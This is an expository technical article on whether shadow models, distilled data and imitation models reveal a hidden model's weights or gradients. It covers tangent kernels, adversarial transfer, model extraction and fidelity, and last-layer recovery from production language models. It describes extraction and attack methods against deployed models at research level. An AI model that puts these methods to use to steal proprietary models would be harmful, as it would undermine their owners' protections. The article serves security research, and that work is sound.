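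The XOR networks A and B give the same answers but have different tangent kernels. Both output 1 on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). If a neuron at exactly zero counts as off, A uses its first neuron for both inputs. The slopes for that neuron's two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight are (0, 1, 1, 1) on one input and (1, 0, 1, 1) on the other, so their inner product is 2. B uses a different neuron for each input, so its inner product is 0. In both networks, each gradient's inner product with itself is 3. A small training step that raises the output on (0, 1) by 0.03 therefore raises the output on (1, 0) by 0.02 in A and not at all in B.

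### Different directions, same kernel

Tangent kernels can also agree when parameter gradients do not. Consider a network with m ReLU neurons in one hidden layer and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x)

Here wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. We draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input x has length 1. We then make a second network the same way from another seed and compare the gradients of the two outputs on the same input.

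The slope for an outgoing weight is the neuron's activation divided by √m. The slopes for its incoming weights are aⱼx/√m if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. Because x has length 1, wⱼ·x is also normal with variance 1. Its ReLU averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the square of its ReLU averages 1/2. In a wide network the sums over neurons settle near these averages:

| Part of the gradient | Squared length in each network | Inner product between the networks | Cosine |
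|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 1/2 | 1/(2π) | 1/π ≈ 0.32 |
| Hidden layer | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole gradient | 1 | 1/(2π) | about 0.16 |

In the hidden layer, each term contains the product of two unrelated outgoing weights. These products are negative as often as positive, so they cancel out. In the output layer, the terms don't cancel because ReLU activations are never negative.

Neither network has learned anything, so the cosine of 0.16 is not evidence of a shared solution. It would be the same even if the two networks received different inputs. The cosine between loss gradients can have the opposite sign, because each loss gradient equals the gradient of the output times the slope of the loss with respect to the output. If one network's output is too high and the other's is too low, that cosine is −0.16.

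Matching the neurons would help only when the input has very few values. With two or three input values, a wide network contains a near copy of almost every neuron in the other network. The width this requires grows exponentially with the number of input values, so it is impractical for photographs.

The tangent kernels of the two networks nevertheless agree. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, both kernels approach

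K = [sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ] / (2π)

This equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs. With 10,000 neurons, the value for identical inputs typically differs from 1 by less than 2 percent. The kernels agree because each one averages over all the neurons in one network, and the neurons in both networks come from the same distribution, whereas the cosine between networks pairs individual neurons that are unrelated.

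### The infinite-width result and its limits

The kernel matters because it determines how a network learns. Suppose a network trains on one example x′ with the correct output y and the loss ½(f(x′) − y)². A step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η(f(x′) − y) times the output's gradient on x′. For a small step, the output on any other input x then changes by

−η (f(x′) − y) K(x, x′)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that as the layers of such a network become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches fixed values and stays there throughout training. In a very wide network, so many weights contribute to the output that each one needs to change only slightly to fit the data. Two infinitely wide networks with different seeds therefore learn by the same rule, even though their parameter gradients point in different directions. Their answers can still differ because their random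 initial weights give them different starting outputs. Training removes this difference on the training examples but only partly on other inputs.

In this limit the hidden neurons hardly change, so the network learns almost no new features. Ordinary networks do learn features. Morcos and colleagues, for example, found that networks trained on real labels had different late-layer features from networks trained on random labels. An ordinary network's kernel changes as its features do, and the infinite-width result doesn't guarantee that it changes in the same way in two runs.

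Research on dataset distillation gives some idea of how much this matters. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few artificial images, chosen so that a network trained on them does well on real ones. Nguyen and colleagues computed such images from the infinite-width kernel. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, compared these with their own images, distilled using ordinary networks with 128 filters per layer. The table shows the test accuracy of networks trained on one artificial image per class.

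| Images and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-based images, 1,024 filters per layer | 49.9% | 15.7% |
| Kernel-based images, 128 filters per layer | 38.3% | 18.2% |
| Images distilled with ordinary networks, 128 filters per layer | 46.3% | 24.3% |

At 128 filters, the kernel-based images did worse on both datasets, as one would expect if the kernel describes ordinary networks poorly. A wider network closed the gap on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, so width can't fully explain it. The two distillation methods also differ in other ways.

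### How trajectory matching works

The method of Cazenavette and colleagues, called trajectory matching, is the basis for a bolder claim about weights and gradients. It works as follows:

1. Train many networks, called experts, on the real data and save their weights after every epoch. For CIFAR there were 200 experts.
2. Pick an expert and an epoch at random, and copy the expert's weights at that epoch into a new network, the student.
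3. Train the student for N steps on the artificial images.
4. Measure how far the student's weights are from those the expert reached after M steps on the real data, where M is much larger than N.
5. Adjust the pixels of the artificial images to reduce this distance, and start again from step 2.

The distance in step 4 is

‖student after N steps − expert after M steps‖² / ‖expert at the start − expert after M steps‖²

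The measure is 0 if the student reaches the expert's later weights exactly and 1 if it never moves from its starting weights. Earlier methods matched the gradient of a single step. Small errors added up over longer training, and networks trained on the images these methods produced strayed further from the expert.

Each student starts from an expert's own weights, so the artificial images only need to guide a network from a point already on the expert's path. The same images have to work for 200 experts, each with its own initial and final weights, so they don't contain a single set of final weights. To test the images, Cazenavette and colleagues trained networks from new random initializations and measured only their accuracy. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, these networks reached about 72 percent, compared with 85 percent for training on all the real data.

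Even a student that starts on an expert's path soon leaves it. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing the Accumulated Trajectory Error to Improve Dataset Distillation*, point out that during distillation the student returns to the expert's weights before every short stretch of training. Someone who later trains a network on the finished images has no expert to return to. The error after each stretch is the sum of three parts:

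new error = old error + effect of starting from the wrong weights + new matching error

Distillation reduces only the last part. Du and colleagues trained one network on the artificial images for 50 epochs without interruption, and others for two epochs at a time from an expert's saved weights. The uninterrupted network ended with a much higher test loss. They reduced the problem by training the experts so that the path was less sensitive to small errors, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 40.1 to 43.2 percent with ten images per class. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes another method that replaces the experts' irregular paths with straight ones to improve stability.

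### The claim that distilled data reproduce a hidden model's weights

Organizations sometimes publish distilled data in place of sensitive records. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Turning Black Box into White Box* that this is unsafe because an outsider can train a model on the published images and obtain "similar weights" to those of the hidden model behind them. If so, the outsider could use their own model's features and gradients as if they were the target's.

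The attack has three stages. First, the outsider records the loss curve of a network trained on the published images, and a classifier uses the curve to guess the distillation method and the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the classifier picked the right combination out of 20 about 80 percent of the time. Next, the outsider runs a membership test on the activations of their own model. Finally, they use that model to guide an image generator toward pictures that resemble the real training data.

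Chen and colleagues had both the hidden models and the outsider's models, so they could have measured the distance or the cosine between their weights, but they report neither. They infer that the weights are similar from the success of the attacks, but their own results suggest that something else made the attacks work. The outsider's model was always a ResNet18, even when the hidden model was an AlexNet or a VGG11. Those networks have different numbers of weights in different arrangements, so their weights could not be similar to a ResNet18's. Yet with one of the best distillation methods and 1,000 images per class, the membership test was 93 to 94 percent accurate for all four hidden architectures.

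The membership results have a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues used 80 percent of the training set for distillation and took their "member" examples from the other 20 percent. Those examples were never used in distillation, so the test could not have detected that they were. For CIFAR-10, the additional data came from CINIC-10, a similar collection that also includes shrunken ImageNet photographs. If the non-members came from there, the test may just have learned to tell the two collections apart. The test did much worse without hidden-layer activations (67 percent accuracy instead of 88 in one setting), which also fits this explanation, because hidden layers contain a lot of information about an image's style and quality.

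Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which starts from the observation that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, tend to converge to a stationary point, a set of weights where the gradient is zero. But a loss function can have a huge number of stationary points. The XOR networks A and B have quite different weights, yet both have zero squared error and therefore zero gradient. Reordering a network's neurons produces more stationary points. Two training runs can therefore reach different ones.

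Their Theorem 3.1 compares two networks under much stricter conditions:

- Both start from exactly the same weights.
- Both datasets have the same number of examples with the same labels, and each input in one differs from its counterpart in the other by less than δ.
- The network's outputs change smoothly with its weights and inputs, which is not true of ReLU networks.

For any chosen distance and number of steps, the theorem guarantees that the two networks stay within that distance if δ is small enough. Chen and colleagues use it to explain why similar sets of artificial images produce similar loss curves. It can't show that a model trained on artificial images resembles one trained on real data, because it assumes that the two sets of images correspond one to one and that the networks share an initialization. The CIFAR experiments compressed 40,000 real images into sets of 1,000 to 10,000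 artificial ones, so they can't meet the first assumption, and an outsider rarely knows the target's initialization. Another theorem, about training one model on another's outputs, also assumes a shared initialization.

### How far apart two runs can drift

Even with a shared initialization, the theorem guarantees very little over a long run. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the loss at the weights θ, and suppose that it changes by at most L per unit of distance:

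‖g(θ) − g(θ′)‖ ≤ L ‖θ − θ′‖

Two runs on the same data begin a distance d₀ apart. In each step, both subtract η times their own gradient. The distance between them can therefore grow by at most η times the difference between the gradients, which is at most L times the current distance:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ dₜ + ηL dₜ = (1 + ηL) dₜ

Repeating this for t steps gives

dₜ ≤ (1 + ηL)ᵗ d₀

If the data differ as well, so that the two gradients can differ by up to e even at identical weights, each step adds up to ηe. The total is then

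dₜ ≤ (1 + ηL)ᵗ d₀ + (e/L) [(1 + ηL)ᵗ − 1]

In Theorem 3.1 the first term is zero because of the shared initialization. The second term still grows exponentially. For ηL = 0.01, the factor (1 + ηL)ᵗ takes these values:

| Steps | Factor |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁴³ |

To guarantee that two runs stay within a given distance for 1,000 steps, the initial difference would have to be about 21,000 times smaller than that distance. For 10,000 steps, even an initial difference the size of the rounding error in a single weight would be too large.

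The bound in Chen and colleagues' proof is looser still, because its growth rate includes the square root of the number of weights. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so the square root is about 3,300. With their learning rate of 0.01 and the formula's other two constants set to 1 for illustration, the bound grows about 200-fold per step, or by a factor of about 10²³ over ten steps.

Real training runs separate much more slowly than this bound allows, and Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in the difference over training as a whole. The bound covers the worst case, in which every step stretches the difference as much as possible, so it doesn't show that two runs will separate. It doesn't guarantee that they stay close either, and the runs that researchers have measured ended far apart. Anyone who claims that two models have similar weights or parameter gradients therefore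 has to measure them.

### Small models can predict how data affect large ones

Two networks can respond to training data in similar ways even if their weights can't be compared. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four produced by automatic selection methods. For each test, they checked whether the datasets that gave the small models a low loss also gave a low loss to the largest models, which had 760 million weights.

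The losses of models with 57 million weights usually correlated strongly with those of the largest models, though the small models used 175 times less computing power. On some tests the correlation held even when the small models' answers were no better than guesses. A stand-in that can't do a task can therefore still show which data would help a larger model do it.

The match was weaker for the smallest models, which had 40 million weights and used 370 times less computing power. Their losses still tracked those of the largest models on four of six tests, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. The 57-million-weight models predicted the effect of the data well for most individual questions on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, but often failed to do so on SQuAD.

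A second experiment comes closer to the tangent kernel. Khaddaj and colleagues used image classifiers of different widths and a method called TRAK, which scores how much each training example affects a given answer. Like the tangent kernel, these scores are computed from the gradients of a network's outputs with respect to its parameters. The researchers added up the scores of the examples in a random subset of the training data to predict the loss after training on it. They then trained large networks on many such subsets and compared the predicted ranking of the losses with the actual one.

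On ImageNet, scores from the large network had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the actual losses, compared with 0.19 for scores from networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the scores became much worse only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller. A small stand-in predicts the losses almost as well as the large network, but neither predicts them very well. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low correlations partly to the scoring method and partly to the randomness of training, which makes a network's loss vary even when the data stay the same.

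These results support using a shadow model to judge which kinds of data affect a target, but they offer much less support for conclusions about a single record. The language models were trained on entirely different datasets and the image classifiers on large random subsets, so neither experiment isolates the effect of one record.

### Input gradients and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. It transfers if it also fools another model. Transfer is the most common practical test of whether a shadow model's input gradients resemble the target's.

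Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple relation between the two. Let s be the stand-in's input gradient and t the target's. For a small change of length r, the most damaging direction for the stand-in is along s, so the change is r·s/‖s‖. To first order, it raises the target's loss by

r (s·t)/‖s‖ = r ‖t‖ × cosine(s, t)

An attacker who could see the target would move along t instead and raise the loss by r‖t‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of that increase the attacker can get using only the stand-in. If it is 0.5, a change designed on the stand-in raises the target's loss half as much as one designed on the target.

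Demontis and colleagues compared the gradients of stand-in and target models on handwritten digits, face recognition and Android malware detection. In the digit experiments, the target and the stand-in trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker never queried the target. Stand-ins whose gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the target's produced more successful attacks. Simpler stand-ins also tended to work better than complex ones, because their loss depended less on which training examples they received. Targets with large input gradients were also easier to fool.

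*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives stronger evidence that gradient alignment causes transfer. It compares eight pairs of small digit classifiers trained to have parallel input gradients with eight pairs trained to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92 percent for the parallel pairs and 17 percent for the perpendicular pairs. In *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (2021), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues also increased transfer with a method designed to bring different models' gradient directions closer together.

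Large image classifiers seem to contradict this. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet classifiers with different architectures. The average cosine between the input gradients of two models was only 0.01 to 0.04. For a 224 × 224 color photograph, the chance level is about 0.003 for a single image and lower for an average over many, so the gradients were slightly related. But by the formula above, only 1 to 4 percent of the damage should transfer. Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that all five models classified correctly, changed them to fool one model, and tested the changed photographs on the others. The size of a change is the typical amount by which it alters a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

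| Change to the photographs | Size | Other models still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small change, optimized for one model | 1.2 to 1.6 | 84 to 100% |
| Large change, optimized for one model | about 23 | 5 to 39% |
| One large step along one model's gradient | about 23 | 7 to 25% |
| Random noise | about 24 | 67 to 86% |

The small changes hardly transferred, as the formula predicts, but the large ones transferred well and did far more harm than random noise of about the same size. The formula approximates the loss as a straight line, which is reasonable only for small changes, so another mechanism must explain why the large ones transfer.

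The likely explanation is that the models have similar decision boundaries, the places where a model's answer changes from one class to another. Liu and colleagues plotted these around a photograph and found that the boundaries of all five models nearly coincided. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that even models of different types have boundaries that are close together in both adversarial and arbitrary directions. A change large enough to cross one model's boundary will therefore often cross another's, even if their gradients at the original photograph point in different directions.

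The models are less similar beyond the boundary. When a photograph changed to fool one of the models also fooled two others, those two gave the same wrong answer in only 13 to 35 percent of cases. When Liu and colleagues tried to make one model give a particular wrong answer, another model gave that answer at most 4 percent of the time. When they designed the change on four models at once, success on an unseen model rose to between 11 and 46 percent, although these changes were also larger. An evaluator who uses one stand-in could therefore predict that a hidden model will fail on an altered image, but usually couldn't predict which wrong answer it will give.

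Three of the five models were ResNets of different depths, but changes designed on one ResNet did not reliably transfer better to another ResNet than to the two other models. The experiment did not include two runs of the same architecture with different seeds, which would be the closest comparison for a shadow model.

### A check with two shadow models

An auditor can make that comparison with models of their own. If the target and the shadow models come from the same recipe and differ only in their seeds, two shadow models should resemble each other about as much as either resembles the target. The check needs at least two shadow models and a few hundred examples, including some unusual ones:

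1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for each example in both models. Take the cosine for each layer, before and after matching the neurons.
2. Compute the output's parameter gradients in each model, using the score of one fixed class. Take the inner product for every pair of examples, which gives one table per model, and compare the two tables with the CKA formula.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for each example in both models, and take the cosine.
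4. Repeat steps 1 and 3 with the examples mismatched, so that each cosine compares one model's gradient on one example with the other model's gradient on a different example.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with the two models as they were before training.

Steps 4 and 5 provide baselines, and only similarity beyond them is evidence that the two runs learned something in common. For the wide random networks above, the cosine between output gradients would be about 0.16 in both steps, and the tangent kernels would match almost perfectly before any training. The auditor can also test the code by comparing a model with a copy whose neurons have been reordered. After neuron matching, all the cosines should be 1.

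| What matches between the shadow models | What one of them may reveal about the target |
|---|---|
| Parameter gradients, after neuron matching | How a record affects the weights, but only if the auditor can also match the target's neurons, which requires its weights |
| Tangent kernels | Which kinds of training examples affect an answer |
| Input gradients | Which small changes to an input are likely to alter the answer |

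For larger changes to the input, the auditor should test transfer directly, because Liu and colleagues found that changes often transferred between models even when their gradients were nearly perpendicular. The auditor designs the changes on one shadow model, counts how often they alter the other shadow model's answers, and compares this with random changes of the same size.

The auditor should also repeat the check with shadow models trained on different records, since the auditor will rarely have the target's own data. If the target's architecture or learning rate is also unknown, the shadow models will probably resemble each other more than they resemble the target. The auditor then has good reason to abandon the inference if the shadow models agree poorly with each other, but still needs to run the other checks if they agree well.

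## Imitating a hidden model from its outputs

An outsider who has no labeled data for a shadow model can instead send inputs to the hidden model and train an imitation model on its answers. Imitation models often match the hidden model's accuracy but still disagree with it on many inputs, even though each training step pushes them toward its answers.

### Accuracy and fidelity

An imitation model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target. Suppose that a target answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and that two developers imitate it:

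| | Loose copy | Close copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 815 | 880 |
| Only the target right | 85 | 20 |
| Only the copy right | 85 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 80 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the copy | 90% | 90% |
| Fidelity | 82.5% | 96% |

Both copies are exactly as accurate as the target, but the loose copy repeats only 10 of the target's 100 wrong answers. Its fidelity is barely above the level that two unrelated models of this accuracy would reach, which is about 81 percent.

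*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, which means giving correct answers, from fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the target. The two goals conflict whenever the target makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. A company that wants a cheap substitute could use either kind of copy, but an evaluator who wants to know where the target fails needs a faithful one. The paper also defines a stricter goal, functional equivalence, which means giving the same output as the target on every possible input.

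### What labels, probabilities and text reveal

A label shows only which class the target gave the highest probability. Full probabilities also show how close the decision was. A classifier might label two photographs "cat", one with 98 percent for cat and the other with 51 percent for cat and 48 percent for lynx. Only the probabilities show that the second photograph lies near a decision boundary. Some services also return logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the only extra information in the logits is their average.

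More detailed outputs don't always make much difference. Jagielski and colleagues imitated a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images by training a large ResNet on its answers for 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The ResNet's fidelity was 96.2 percent when it was trained on all of the classifier's probabilities and 95.9 percent when it was trained on only the five highest. These figures use a lenient measure that considers five answers per photograph. The same kind of network reached 95.1 percent when it was trained on the ordinary ImageNet labels, without any queries to the classifier. Most of the fidelity therefore came from both models being good at the task.

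Language models usually return only text, which contains one token drawn from the model's probabilities at each position, not the probabilities themselves. Estimating a token probability of 10 percent with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 independent replies. But a long reply may also contain reasoning steps, from which a student model can learn how to reach the answer.

Randomness in the target's replies also limits fidelity. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, studied a kind of classifier that converts each image into random pulses and can therefore label the same image differently each time. On average, their target gave its most frequent label for a CIFAR-10 test image only 80.9 percent of the time, so no imitation model could match its individual replies more often than that. The same applies to a language model that samples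 its answers. If it answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, an imitation model that always answers "yes" matches 70 percent of its replies, while a perfect copy that also samples matches only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent. A fair test therefore also measures how often the target gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

### How far randomness in training limits fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely an outsider could imitate a target model when the outsider knew everything about its training except, in some cases, its random choices. The target classified the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST with about 90 percent accuracy. The researchers trained imitation models on the target's answers, ten per setting, and varied whether these models shared its initialization and data order.

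| Inputs | Both shared | Only data order shared | Only initialization shared | Neither shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Even with both shared, fidelity on test images reached only 93.7 percent. Sharing just one of the two made no difference. The only remaining randomness came from rounding differences on graphics processors, which are enough to make two runs produce different models. On random pixels, the imitation models disagreed with the target about 40 percent of the time, so fidelity on ordinary images doesn't reliably predict fidelity on unusual ones.

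The target is right on only about 90 percent of the test images, so a fidelity of 93.4 percent means that the imitation models repeated at least a third of its errors. The imitation models were much better than the loose copy above. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even someone with the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4 percent. That limit applies only to this task and training method. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they reached 97.6 percent with 4,000 queries, because the task is easier and they also trained on images the target had not labeled for them.

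### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that is too small may be unable to match its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, avoided this problem by giving both models the same architecture, so that a student with the teacher's weights would match it perfectly.

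Stanton and colleagues found that distillation worked with a tiny network and handwritten digits. The teacher had trained on only 200 images, and students trained on its answers for hundreds of thousands of images agreed with it on over 99 percent of test images. But with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80 percent, even after they added 50,000 artificial images. When the teacher was the averaged probabilities of five networks, the best student reached 86 percent agreement. Students trained to imitate a completely different teacher often agreed with the five-network teacher nearly as well.

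Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations for why a student network fails to match its teacher. The student may have seen too few of the teacher's answers to identify the right function, or training may have failed to find weights that fit the answers it had seen. They found that the main problem was training. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79 percent of the images it trained on after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000 passes.

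They then started students at various points on the line between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started at most 25 percent of the way to the teacher ended in a different low-loss region and disagreed substantially with the teacher. Those that started at least 37.5 percent of the way reached nearly 100 percent agreement on the training images. An outsider can't use this method because it requires the teacher's final weights. Starting from the teacher's initial weights didn't improve test agreement, which was 77.1 percent compared with 77.2 percent from random weights, although it made the students' features slightly more similar to the teacher's.

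A student's high accuracy is not evidence that it has copied its teacher. When teacher and student had the same architecture, the least faithful ResNet-56 students were more accurate than their teacher, and students' accuracy fell as their fidelity rose.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared students trained on a teacher's outputs with two controls, in experiments with more than 4,000 networks. The first control started from the same initial weights as the teacher but trained independently. The second trained like a student, but on a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. On a reduced version of ImageNet, real students disagreed with their teacher on 15.1 percent of test images, and independent networks disagreed with it on 15.3 percent. The networks trained on the fake teacher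 were the most accurate, so even an improvement in accuracy doesn't show that a student has learned anything specific from a real teacher.

These teachers had fitted their training labels almost perfectly. The students trained on the same images, so the teachers' answers gave them little information beyond the labels. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teachers on altered images, which kept them from fitting the labels so closely, distillation reduced disagreement from 19.6 to 13.6 percent. Agreement on the teacher's errors rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than agreement on its correct answers. Part of this difference may arise because agreement on correct answers usually starts high and has less room to rise.

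Imitation looks more successful in physics classifiers. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), students learned to identify the particles behind sprays of debris in a collider. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested and cut the average KL divergence by more than half. It also made students more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes, and two students with different architectures made almost the same predictions after learning from one teacher. Distillation can therefore copy much of a target's particular behavior, but not reliably. Even when the architectures match, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports fidelity below 100 percent in every case.

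### Imitating language models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of imitating Llama-3.3-70B with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the same family, using 1,000 queries each. They measured accuracy on six sets of questions. For fidelity they used BERTScore, which compares the wording and meaning of two texts, on separate open-ended prompts. Three of the methods came out as follows:

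| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the target's full responses | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Train only on the answers extracted from its responses | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| Train on full responses, including replies to follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |

The first two models are almost equally accurate, but only the first writes much like the target. The second model's low score may reflect its style more than the content of its answers, so it is not quite like the loose copy in the earlier example. The smaller model could already follow instructions before it saw any of the target's responses, so some of its accuracy and its resemblance to the target must come from something other than those responses.

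More queries did not reliably help. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues increased the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000, fidelity fell sharply for two of the four methods they tested this way, and the model trained only on extracted answers became clearly less accurate.

A student can also lose behavior that the usual scores don't measure. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues point out in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) that a distilled model can match its teacher's perplexity or accuracy but differ substantially in truthfulness and how it judges ethical questions. One likely reason is that the training text contains few examples of either. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report such losses instead of treating an unchanged score as proof of success.

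Agreement on single tokens can be just as misleading, so *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses. If two models choose the same next token 99 percent of the time and their differences are independent, only about 13 percent of their 200-token responses will be identical (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). After the first difference, the models are also continuing different texts.

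### Recovering weights from the shape of the function

Parameter recovery treats the target's weights as unknowns and solves for them. Because it doesn't rely on training a new network that ends up close to the target, it doesn't matter whether separate training runs reach the same solution.

The method is easiest to understand for ReLU networks, whose output is piecewise linear. The graph of such a function consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, and with one hidden layer, each fold marks the inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. The XOR network A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and has three pieces:

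| Inputs | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ below 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ above 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both slopes fall by 2 at the second fold. This change equals the second neuron's outgoing weight, −2, times its incoming weights, (1, 1). The position of the fold gives the bias, because the neuron's total input must be zero there. The fold alone doesn't show which side the neuron is active on, since ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) bend by the same amount at the same place. Two neurons have four possible combinations of active sides, but only one makes the output constant where x₁ + x₂ is negative.

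The weights are still not unique, because rescaling or reordering neurons leaves every fold unchanged. Parameter recovery can therefore find the weights only up to such symmetries, which is enough to reproduce every output but not to determine the target's exact parameter gradients.

The example also shows why ordinary imitation can learn the wrong function. Network B gives the same answers as A on the four XOR inputs, but its fold lies along the line x₁ = x₂. A student trained only on those four inputs can't tell A from B, but the location of the fold is enough to distinguish them.

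Some services explain a model's decisions by showing its input gradients, which are the slopes in the table. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, by Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, shows that one gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. For a ReLU network with h neurons in one hidden layer, the number of queries needed to reconstruct it grows only as h log h, however many inputs the network has, provided that no neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of the others'.

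### How far parameter recovery has reached

Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer from their logits alone. They needed logits with 64-bit precision, more inputs than hidden neurons, and the same condition on the incoming weights. Network A is too small to meet these conditions, but the image classifiers they tested met them. For classifiers of handwritten digits with up to 50,000 weights, the recovered network gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 weights, it differed on two images. When they also used training to correct errors, the two networks still agreed 99.3 percent of the time at 400,000 weights.

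This took about 12 queries per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would need 12 billion queries, even if the method worked on it. The method also got about one estimate in 10,000 wrong, and a single wrong weight distorts the neuron's bias, which affects the output on every input that activates the neuron.

In deeper networks, the folds from different layers mix, and an outsider controls the inputs to later neurons only indirectly. Errors in the first layer also grow in the layers after it. Researchers have since borrowed ideas from code-breaking to recover deeper ReLU networks, as in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). One later method used only the labels a network outputs, and its developers showed that the effort required grows no faster than a power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction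 Really Polynomial?*, found that this result depends on an assumption that becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper, because the events the method needs to observe become exponentially harder to find. They propose a partial workaround.

Deep layers remained hard to recover. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to recover artificial networks using access no real outsider would have, including to gradients, hidden activations and the target's own weights. They recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU architecture in any of eight attempts. With Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, they recovered between 51 and 57. A likely reason is that a ReLU neuron passes on nothing when it is off.

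Some networks are impossible to recover in practice. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a small network can output zero everywhere except in a tiny region that an outsider would have to find by trial and error. If the region depends on ten pixels with 256 possible values each, finding it takes on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. A hidden model could therefore respond differently to a rare input without any outsider discovering it. They also prove that if P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, no efficient method can decide in general whether two networks compute the same function, even given both sets of weights.

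### The last layer of production language models

The ReLU methods don't work on commercial language models, for reasons listed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). These models take tokens as inputs, and an outsider can't change a token by a tiny amount. They also contain attention and other components that the methods can't handle, return outputs of limited precision, and are far larger than any network recovered so far. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output end and recovered only the last layer.

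That layer multiplies a hidden vector by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token. In LLaMA 7B, the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so every list of 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W. Anyone with enough of these lists can use linear algebra to compute the number of independent columns, which is the model's width, and the space they span.

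W itself remains ambiguous, because multiplying W by an invertible matrix and the hidden vector by that matrix's inverse leaves the logits unchanged. Most current models fix the length of the hidden vector just before the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains why this reduces the ambiguity to a rotation, and why no set of logits can determine the rotation.

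Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to such symmetries, for under 20 dollars, and found that the models have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive.

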